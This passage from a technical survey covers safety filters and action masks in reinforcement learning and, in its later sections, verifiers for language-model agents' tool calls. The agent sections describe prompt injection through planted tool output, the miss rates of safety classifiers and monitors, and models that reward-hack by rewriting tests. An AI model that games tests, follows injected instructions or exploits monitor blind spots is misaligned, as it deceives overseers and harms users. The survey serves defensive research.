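Penalties worked worst on the obstacle-avoidance task, because the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best legal command usually lies on the boundary. With a penalty weight of 1, A2C's return fell from −19 to −50 and corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode. A strong penalty can therefore increase the corrections it is meant to discourage.

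Earlier experiments by Bejarano and colleagues with real quadrotors had also found that a penalty proportional to the correction helps.

### Masks that follow the shape of the legal set

The shrinking mask that Krasowski and colleagues tested requires the legal set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of commands, but real limits often link several commands. For example, if the absolute values of two commands may add up to at most 1, the legal set is a diamond with area 2. The largest such box that fits inside it has area 1, so the mask would exclude half of the legal actions.

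Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for convex legal sets that need not be boxes.

The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the legal set through the proposal and shortens the distance from the centre:

b = c + (a − c) × (distance from c to the edge of the legal set) / (distance from c to the edge of the full range)

Here c is the centre, and both distances are measured in the direction of the proposal. In the one-dimensional example, 1.5 becomes 0.375 and 4 becomes 1, as with the shrinking mask. Different proposals always lead to different executed actions, so there is no aliasing. The policy gradient is the ordinary gradient for the proposed action, combined with the results of the executed one.

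The generator mask represents the legal set as a stretched and tilted cube, so it works only for zonotopes, a family of convex shapes that includes the diamond but not the triangle. The learner picks a point z in the cube, and the formula b = c + Gz converts it into legal commands, where c is the center of the legal set and G is a table of numbers that sets the stretch and tilt. For the diamond, the two commands are (z₁ + z₂)/2 and (z₁ − z₂)/2, with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1. The point (1, 1) becomes the corner (1, 0), and the whole square of points covers the whole diamond. More complicated shapes need a cube with more dimensions than there are commands. Several points can then give the same commands, and the learner needs a different gradient formula.

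The distributional mask cuts off the illegal part of the policy's bell curve and rescales the rest, as a mask for a finite list of actions does. Drawing an action from what remains is harder, so Stolz and colleagues use a random walk inside the legal set. The walk takes N³ steps for N commands, or 8 steps for two commands and 216 for six. They also omit a term from the gradient because it is too difficult to compute.

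In four simulated control tasks, PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards with each of the three masks than without one. Part of that gain comes from exploring fewer useless actions and would occur even if none of them were dangerous. *Excluding the Irrelevant* also includes a task where the limit represents the robot's power supply rather than a safety rule.

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) develops approximations for the probabilities that the distributional mask needs. They matter for PPO and for SAC, which uses a measure of the policy's randomness in its updates. A learner that keeps using the uncut bell curve for these calculations gets values for a policy it no longer follows.

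*X-Safe* (2026) applies a ray mask to robot arms, with the arm's current position as the centre. If every possible movement in the proposed direction is safe, the mask leaves the proposed movement unchanged. Otherwise, it scales all movements in that direction down by the same factor. The arm stops only if the policy proposes stopping, and it moves to the edge of the safe set only if the proposed movement was at the edge of the full range. Projection would move the arm to the edge of the safe set whenever the proposed movement went beyond it.

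### What each design costs in coupling

All of these designs keep the system safe if the verifier's model is right. They differ in what the verifier has to supply and how much of the learner the designer has to change:

| Design | What the verifier supplies | What changes in the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, naive record | One legal action | Nothing |
| Projection in the environment | The nearest legal action | Nothing |
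| Penalty in the reward | Also the size of the correction, or a signal that there was one | Nothing, because the environment can subtract the penalty |
| Safe-action record | Also the executed action | The stored records |
| Projection in the policy | The nearest legal action and the filter's slope | The policy, its update and the critic |
| Mask for a finite list | A verdict on every action | Action selection and the update |
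| Continuous mask | The shape of the legal set | Action selection, and for some masks the gradient |

A penalty therefore provides most of its benefit with very little coupling. Markgraf and colleagues took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long to train TD3 when they built the projection into the policy, because the program had to compute the filter's slope for each update. They expect faster software to narrow the gap.

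The verifier's workload also depends on the method. A fallback controller supplies one action, regardless of how many are available. Masking a finite list of actions requires the verifier to check every one, so ten times as many actions take about ten times as long. Masking continuous actions requires describing the set of allowed actions in a form with a known centre and edge, which is harder than checking a single proposed action.

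### Choosing a better substitute

A safe replacement action may still be bad for the task, whether it is chosen at random or because it is nearest to the learner's proposal. To address this, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed that the learner give the shield a ranking of several actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and colleagues that checks several random actions near the proposal, executes the closest safe one, and uses a fallback if none is safe.

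A mask can also take distance into account. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (2026) describes a controller that chooses which industrial machines to connect to a local power network. It moves an illegal action's probability to the safe actions, giving more to those closer to the illegal one. Suppose an illegal action has probability 0.4 and two safe actions have 0.3 each. An ordinary mask would raise both safe actions to 0.5. The distance-based rule could raise the closer one to 0.6 and the other to 0.4. A setting controls how much distance matters, and at one extreme the rule becomes an ordinary mask.

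These methods choose a substitute for the current step only. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, also consider what happens afterwards. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that adds practice: besides learning from real steps, it updates its table with steps from a model of the environment. Their shield works as follows:

1. It checks whether the learner's preferred actions would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the learner carries on.
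2. If not, the shield copies the part of the Q-table that covers the states within reach.
3. It practises in the model with the safety check switched on and updates the copy, so the new values account for future interventions.
4. The learner chooses from the updated copy, with occasional random choices to escape loops. A final safety check covers the action before it runs.

The original Q-table stays unchanged, so a temporary obstacle does not erase what the learner knew about the usual route.

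Jin and colleagues trained a learner in small grid worlds and then changed them. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate that had always been open stayed closed until the third step. The table shows the average number of steps divided by the smallest number possible:

| Method | Blocked route | Delayed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |
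| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with stopping | Never arrives | 1.00 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The shield that stops the learner kept it safe in front of the new obstacles, but the learner never got past them. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a way around them without retraining. Stopping worked perfectly at the gate only because the gate soon opened. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been faster.

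Planning takes time, with each step on the blocked route taking 1.15 seconds for N = 1 and 1.76 seconds for N = 2. The shield is also tied much more closely to the learner than a fallback is, because it needs the learner's Q-table and a model that predicts rewards as well as dangers. Safety still depends only on the final check, so a wrong value in the table can cause a detour but not a collision.

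The shield finds the best safe route only if the model is complete, the horizon is long enough and the obstacles stay still. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of even the larger 7 × 7 grid. A shield that had to avoid all 25 would leave the learner few cells to move to.

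## Spacecraft and drones trained with and without a safety filter

Krasowski and colleagues left the verifier on when they tested their trained quadrotor controllers. On a real vehicle, the verifier software may crash, or engineers may leave it out because it needs too much computing time. The controller then acts alone, never having experienced the results of its illegal proposals. Adding a verifier only after training can also cause trouble, because the controller has never had its commands changed.

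Control engineers usually call an intercepting verifier a safety filter. Aerospace engineers also use the term run time assurance, which means monitoring a controller while it runs and intervening to keep the system safe.

### A switch between two controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs an advanced controller that performs well but may be unsafe with a simple controller that engineers trust. A switch gives control to the simple controller when the advanced one outputs an action that could lead to a state from which the simple controller can't guarantee safety.

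*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) describes a small rover whose trusted controller starts by braking as hard as it can. At its full speed of 0.8 metres per second, with braking of 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. At full speed, the switch therefore gives the trusted controller control if the next step would bring the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle.

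The switch treats the advanced controller as a black box, so it depends very little on how the learner works. But in the original design, the trusted controller stays in charge until someone manually re-enables the advanced one, and the advanced controller doesn't learn from its mistake.

In the Neural Simplex Architecture, the advanced controller is a neural network. After a takeover, the rover returns control to the network once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This distance includes an extra 0.4 metres that rules out another takeover for the next four steps, which prevents rapid switching. In a second system, an artificial pancreas, the switch simulates the network's behaviour and returns control if no takeover would occur within a set time.

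While the trusted controller controls the rover, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover doesn't execute. The program simulates one step of each proposal and trains the network on the result. The reward is −20,000 points for an unrecoverable proposal, compared with 10,000 for reaching the target.

In 10,000 rover runs, the trusted controller took over in 456, which led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, ending each run at the first unrecoverable action. Retraining cut the number of runs that ended this way from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less. Even after retraining, the network was not safe enough to run without the trusted controller as a backup.

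The artificial pancreas delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its trusted controller can only turn off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once delivered. The network produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the network, so this result shows that retraining can repair a poor controller, but not how much it would improve a good one.

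They also compared two ways of training a pendulum controller from scratch. In one, the trusted controller replaced each unrecoverable action, and the learner recorded the replacement. In the other, the learner recorded its own proposal with a penalty, and the run ended safely. When they tested the controllers without replacing any actions, every run of the first kind included an unrecoverable action and no run of the second kind did. The result was the same for an on-policy and an off-policy learner.

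In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, off-policy learners did well with records of executed actions, but they still had the verifier to correct them. A record that is good enough for a controller that keeps its filter can be useless if the filter is removed. Still, the pendulum comparison changed both the record and what happened after an illegal proposal, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), favors recording the trusted controller's actions when retraining, because this doesn't require a simulation.

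### Docking with the filter on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested agents' dependence on the filter at a larger scale. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They trained 880 agents, ten for each combination of task, filter, training variant and algorithm, and tested each agent with and without the filter.

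One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions, starting 100 to 150 metres away and coming within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a spacecraft could obey the filter and still arrive too fast to dock.

The filters differed in how they corrected unsafe actions and how they determined what was safe. A switching filter hands control to a backup controller, as in Simplex, while a projecting filter makes the smallest safe correction. An explicit filter uses a safe set that designers define in advance, while an implicit filter simulates the backup controller to check whether it could keep the spacecraft safe.

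There were five training variants:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a safety rule
- a filter without a penalty
- a filter with a penalty for each intervention
- a filter, with the executed action in the learning record

The table shows results for PPO agents that trained with a filter and recorded their own proposed actions. The arrows show how the docking success rate changed when the researchers switched the filter off.

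| Task and filter | Success, no penalty | Success, penalty | Violations per run with the filter off (no penalty / penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 155 / 1 |
| 2D, implicit switching | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 148 / 148 |
| 2D, explicit projecting | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 127 / 153 |
| 2D, implicit projecting | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 115 / 156 |
| 3D, explicit switching | 60% → 55% | 94% → 93% | 134 / 1 |
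| 3D, implicit switching | 50% → 44% | 89% → 92% | 152 / 1 |
| 3D, explicit projecting | 68% → 54% | 89% → 89% | 133 / 6 |
| 3D, implicit projecting | 3% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 90 / 78 |

Agents trained without a penalty came to depend on three of the four filters in the two-dimensional task. This dependence does not always show in the success rate. Unpenalised agents trained with the explicit switching filter docked almost as often when it was removed, but they broke the speed limits 155 times per run.

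Penalties produced agents that were nearly independent of the filter in four of the eight cases, and may not have worked more often because they were so small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, so 100 interventions subtracted 0.1 points, while docking earned 1. Speeding lost the agent at least 0.1 points per step, but an agent never receives that larger penalty if the filter prevents it from speeding. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

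In the pendulum tests, PPO agents that recorded their own proposed actions never needed the filter, so switching it off made no difference. Agents that recorded the executed actions kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter, but for an average of only 65 without it. In the docking tasks, agents that recorded the executed actions almost never succeeded, even with the filter on.

The researchers also added filters to agents that had trained without one but with a penalty for violations. In seven of eight cases, the docking success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points. In the eighth, the implicit projecting filter in three dimensions changed every command and cut the success rate from 80% to 3%.

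Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents trained with a filter can always become dependent on it, and that the random seed partly determines whether they do. They recommended training without a filter and penalizing violations or, if training has to be safe, using a filter and penalizing interventions. They also found that filters helped PPO more than SAC, but SAC rarely learned to dock at all, and they suspected that the rewards suited PPO better.

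### Filters and penalties on a quadrotor

Later work tested larger penalties that depend on the size of the correction. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) filtered the learner's actions during training, subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, and started every run from a state that the filter could keep safe. The filter used projection with model predictive control.

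They first trained PPO controllers to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, around a figure-eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the course, so the drone could not follow the course perfectly without breaking the limits. The highest possible score was 250. A higher number in the jerkiness column means the commands changed more abruptly.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps with violations |
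|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

Adding a filter to a controller trained without one lowered its score and could make the flight jerky, because the controller kept pushing against the limits. Part of the drop in score came from obeying the limits.

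Controllers trained with the filter and a weak penalty scored slightly higher with the filter but almost nothing without it. At a penalty weight of 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, about 3 points below the best filtered score. The equal scores suggest that the filter had little left to correct, but the controllers still needed it for safety, because all the controllers broke the limits in tests without it and none did with it.

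With all three changes and a weight of 1, the controller reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that score took about twice the computing time. The extra computation is worthwhile on a real drone, where each step uses flight time, but not in a fast simulation.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained controllers in a more detailed simulation and tested them on a real Crazyflie, with five flights for each version. The controller trained without a filter or penalty averaged 264 out of a possible 375. Training with only a violation penalty raised the average to 312, and the best version trained with a filter averaged 316, so the penalty alone gave most of the improvement. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, where violations fell from 14.3% of steps with the penalty alone to 6.3%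 with the filter. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.

### Training a controller to work alone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues wanted the best performance with a filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead used a filter only in training, partly because noisy position estimates make it hard to run one on a real humanoid robot. They first trained a simulated robot to cross a plane with obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

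| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the robot trained with only a filter did worse than one that had never had a filter. The robot trained with both a filter and a penalty did slightly better than the one trained with only the penalty, but the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The advantage grew to about 4 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The penalty thus accounts for most of the robot's ability to work without the filter, while the filter prevents collisions during training.

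With both, a real humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without a filter. *HULK* (2026) uses the same approach for humanoids that move heavy objects and states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's ideal safety guarantee.

Penalties worked less well for teams of robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tested Yang and colleagues' approach on three simulated robots that controlled their own acceleration. Without the filter, 23% to 67% of runs had collisions. SAC with a filter and no penalty did worse, with collisions in 98.3% of runs in the hardest setting.

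Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. The filter hides the consequences of an unsafe action the learner proposes, so the learner overvalues that action. It also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the learner has no data from the states where it would most need to know what to do.

Separate steps address these problems. The learner estimates values only for actions that the robots executed. The program also generates states in which robots are about to collide, runs the filter on them, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's actions, so no robot has to enter those states.

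| Training under the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Imitating the filter only | 0% | 2% |
| Learning from executed actions and imitating the filter | 0% | 7% |

All the policies trained with three robots. The table shows the share of runs with a collision after the researchers removed the filter. Learning from executed actions was enough to avoid most collisions with three robots, but not in a crowd. With 16 robots, imitation alone had the lowest collision rate, but its robots reached their goals 92.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the combined method.

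Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that, when commands set a robot's velocity directly, imperfect imitation can take the robot only a limited distance into the safety margin around an obstacle. The filter limits the robot's speed of approach to α times its distance from the margin. If the policy never exceeds this limit by more than ν (nu), the robot can enter the margin by at most ν/α. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, that is 5 centimetres, however long the run lasts. For robots that control acceleration, the bound can be most of the margin's width, so the researchers relied on measurements instead.

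In 17 of 18 flights with three to five real Crazyflies and no filter, every drone reached its goal without contact. Leaving out the filter also saves computing time. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle and requires the state of every robot. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot senses nearby.

### Keeping the filter

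Other researchers keep the filter permanently and let the learner rely on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, so the learner never has to trade safety against performance.

The optimality proof by Oh and colleagues supports this choice only if the same perfect filter stays in place. In their experiments with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely allowed no violations in training, while one that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some.

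The results from *CBF-RL* can illustrate what a broken filter would cost. Suppose the filter is missing on 1% of runs:

| Training and use | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Filter only in training, filter 99% available | 1.8% |
| Filter and penalty in training, filter 99% available | 1.1% |
| Filter and penalty in training, filter removed for good | 7.3% |

Training a controller to work without the filter is therefore most useful as a second layer of protection, unless the filter is too slow or unreliable to run. Imitating the filter requires much more access to it during training than a penalty does, because the program has to query it in states the robots never visited. The finished controller, however, needs no connection to the filter.

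The calculation assumes that filter failures are no more common on difficult runs than on easy ones. If a faulty position sensor sends wrong readings to both the filter and the controller, the controller's training gives much less protection than calculated.

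## Checking a language-model agent's tool calls before they run

A language-model agent carries out tasks by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that gives the tool's name and details such as a recipient and an amount. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to write its next step. A verifier can check the call before it runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the same distinction between proposed and executed actions to tool calls as to robots.

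### A rule for bank transfers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing safety rules for such agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The user may also know other people called Bob, so one rule covers transfers outside the family:

1. **Trigger:** The model writes a call to the transfer tool. AgentSpec detects the call before the tool runs.
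2. **Check:** A short function tests whether the recipient is a verified family member. If so, the transfer goes ahead.
3. **Response:** If not, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. The transfer runs only if the user agrees.

Other rules can end the task, run a fixed action, or send the model the rule it broke so that it can choose another action.

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. In two categories the agent wrote harmless code instead, and no rule applied. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 (91%) of the 364 programs the agent tried to run. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm.

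In a simulated household, the rules stopped a robot from completing any hazardous task, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds for code, where runs averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, where runs averaged 10 seconds. Asking a person or the model takes longer.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the robot instead, the rules caught only 71% of unsafe cases. One rule banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

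### Evidence that the model cannot supply

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it checks, so *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes those facts from the system's own records instead of the conversation. In its example, an online shop's agent reads a false note that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The note leads the agent to charge an exchange to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

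LeanGuard checks the shop's database, finds that the card is not on the customer's account and that the customer has not confirmed the exchange, and blocks the call. It returns the rules the call broke and a hint to ask the customer. After the customer confirms on a separate screen, the agent issues the call again and LeanGuard allows it. The confirmation is valid once and only for that exact call. LeanGuard also records each call before running it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its result is unknown.

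Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies its rules correctly, but the proof doesn't show that the rules are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise distinguishes a verifier that always gives the same answer from one that gives the correct answer.

They tested five models on simulated customer service, with 278 tasks per model for each version:

| | No verifier | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
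|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out legally | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The agents executed at least 33 forbidden data-changing calls without the verifier and none with it. The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant only when the verifier refused calls without stating a reason.

### A classifier in a deployed product

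Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. The classifier is a general language model given written instructions, unlike the Atari classifier.

Fixed rules apply first, and Anthropic lets users add their own. The classifier doesn't check read-only tools or edits inside the project folder. It checks other calls, including most shell commands, in up to two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and tends to block. If it flags a call, the second reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output.

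| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked by mistake (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The miss rate was measured on only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 such calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block.

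Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the classifier with human approval. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced the text of one approval request with a dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

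In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The 17%, 11% and 7% miss rates come from different tests, so they aren't evidence of a steady improvement.

### Log, ask, refuse or rewrite

**Logging** a call causes no delay but can't undo a payment or recall an email, so it is better suited to reversible actions. Claude Code, for example, lets edits inside the project run unchecked because the user can review them afterwards. Blocking irreversible changes can also help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes forbidden database changes that produce no error but make the task impossible to complete.

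**Asking a person** adds knowledge that the verifier lacks. *Agentao* (2026) includes this option in its permission function, which can allow a call, deny it or ask a person. But frequent questions tire people. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode therefore asks the user only after it has blocked three calls in a row or twenty in a session.

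**Refusing with a reason** works like the gearbox's veto and redraw, because the model has to choose again. But a language model's probabilities depend on the conversation, so adding the refusal changes them without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can also use the reason to plan its next step.

The model can still repeat a refused call. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, one small model made 1.9 attempts per refused action when it was given no reason for the refusal, and 1.4 when it was given one. *OSGuard* (2026) therefore limits retries.

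Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, compared refusal with ending the task. They used the same classifier for both and tested GPT-4o on tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the material it read:

| Response | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return the classifier's analysis | 1.2% | 42.8% |

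Returning the analysis was almost as safe as ending the task and let the agent complete twice as many tasks. But the version that ended the task also had a separate input filter, which may explain part of the difference.

A second test isolates the effect of giving the agent the reason for a safety rating. With a smaller model, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 26.0% when the agent received only the rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis. The agent completed about 52% of users' tasks in the first two conditions and 58% in the third.

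**Rewriting** a call resembles projection, because the verifier looks for a similar legal call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such a call and proves that the rules allow it. They applied it to 252 refusals caused by details such as the payment method, and it found a legal version for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the tests, so its effect on agents is unknown.

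A rewritten tool call may follow the rules but not do what the user wants. If 60 of an account's spending limit of 100 is already spent, the verifier could reduce a payment of 70 to 40. That is useful for a donation but not for a bill that the user has to pay in full.

### When a blocked call becomes training data

A model's weights usually stay fixed in deployment. Blocking a tool call affects the rest of the conversation, but unless the software saves a record of the block, the model is just as likely to propose the same call in the next conversation. During reinforcement learning, the blocked call can also change the weights.

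GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt each task several times, then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains tool-using models this way but leaves the tools' output out of the update. If a verifier's refusal arrives as tool output, the model trains on the call it proposed but not on the refusal, and the verifier acts as part of the environment.

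Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. One solves it, one cheats by rewriting the tests, and two fail. Passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. The table shows each attempt's score minus the group's average, which determines the direction of the update:

| Treatment of the cheating attempt | Solution | Cheating | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
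| Subtract a penalty of 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Discard it | +0.67 | No update | −0.33 |
| Block the rewrite, so the attempt fails the original tests | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If a tool call that cheats is blocked, the model scores no better than if it had failed the task, and a large penalty can push the score below that of failing. But if the model solves the task after the call is blocked, the whole attempt earns a high score, and the training update makes the blocked call more likely too unless the designer penalizes it.

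Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalizing answers that a monitor found suspicious with discarding them. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could replace the test function. In one version the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score, in another it was a fixed amount for scores above a threshold, and a third version discarded flagged answers. They ran each version ten times.

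Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones reduced it, but with the largest penalty based on the suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. In some runs with discarding, the model still learned to cheat.

A penalty can work even if the monitor makes mistakes. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

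In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used number puzzles that a model could cheat on by editing the puzzle or its test. They first trained a model on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in over 96% of cases. Cutting the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 brought the rate below 20% in each case, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly. Telling the model not to alter the tests also reduced cheating but made it much worse at solving the puzzles.

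Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. The model then hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of puzzles. Unlike discarding attempts during reinforcement learning, this keeps the model from ever learning to cheat from the examples.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare blocking tool calls during training with penalising or discarding them. In both experiments, the cheating was code in a single answer, not a series of tool calls. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making test files read-only, which would block one form of cheating, but they did not test this. It is therefore unclear whether blocking has the same advantage over penalties here as it had in the Atari games.

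### What carries over poorly

Whether a tool call is allowed often depends on what the user meant, which a verifier can't observe directly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

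*ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to extract facts, such as where a detail in a call came from, and leaves the decision to fixed rules. This makes the decision easier to check, but an error in the extracted facts can still lead to a wrong decision.

A mask needs a list of possible actions, and nobody can list every shell command. A rule for an upload tool can check which file the agent is sending, but a shell command is a line of text, and many commands can send the same file. *Tether* (2026) gives an example where a rule for a general shell tool can only approximate what its designer intended.

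LeanGuard blocks any call whose effects it can't determine. In a second benchmark, which tested attacks on agents, these made up 13% of the calls it blocked. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

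A shield needs a model of everything that could happen, and no such model exists for the internet or a company's computer systems. Without one, a check on the next call can miss a step that makes later harm unavoidable, as in the water-tank example. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) names four features of language-model agents that the classical theory of monitors doesn't handle well: fallible judgements about the rules, irreversible effects, actions that can contain unlimited data, and outside text that influences what the agent proposes.

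Unlike the tank, a tool-using agent can often stop without causing harm, so a refusal rarely leaves it with no legal action. But an agent can also do harm through what it writes to the user, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks of this kind succeeded in 41.0% of cases without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.
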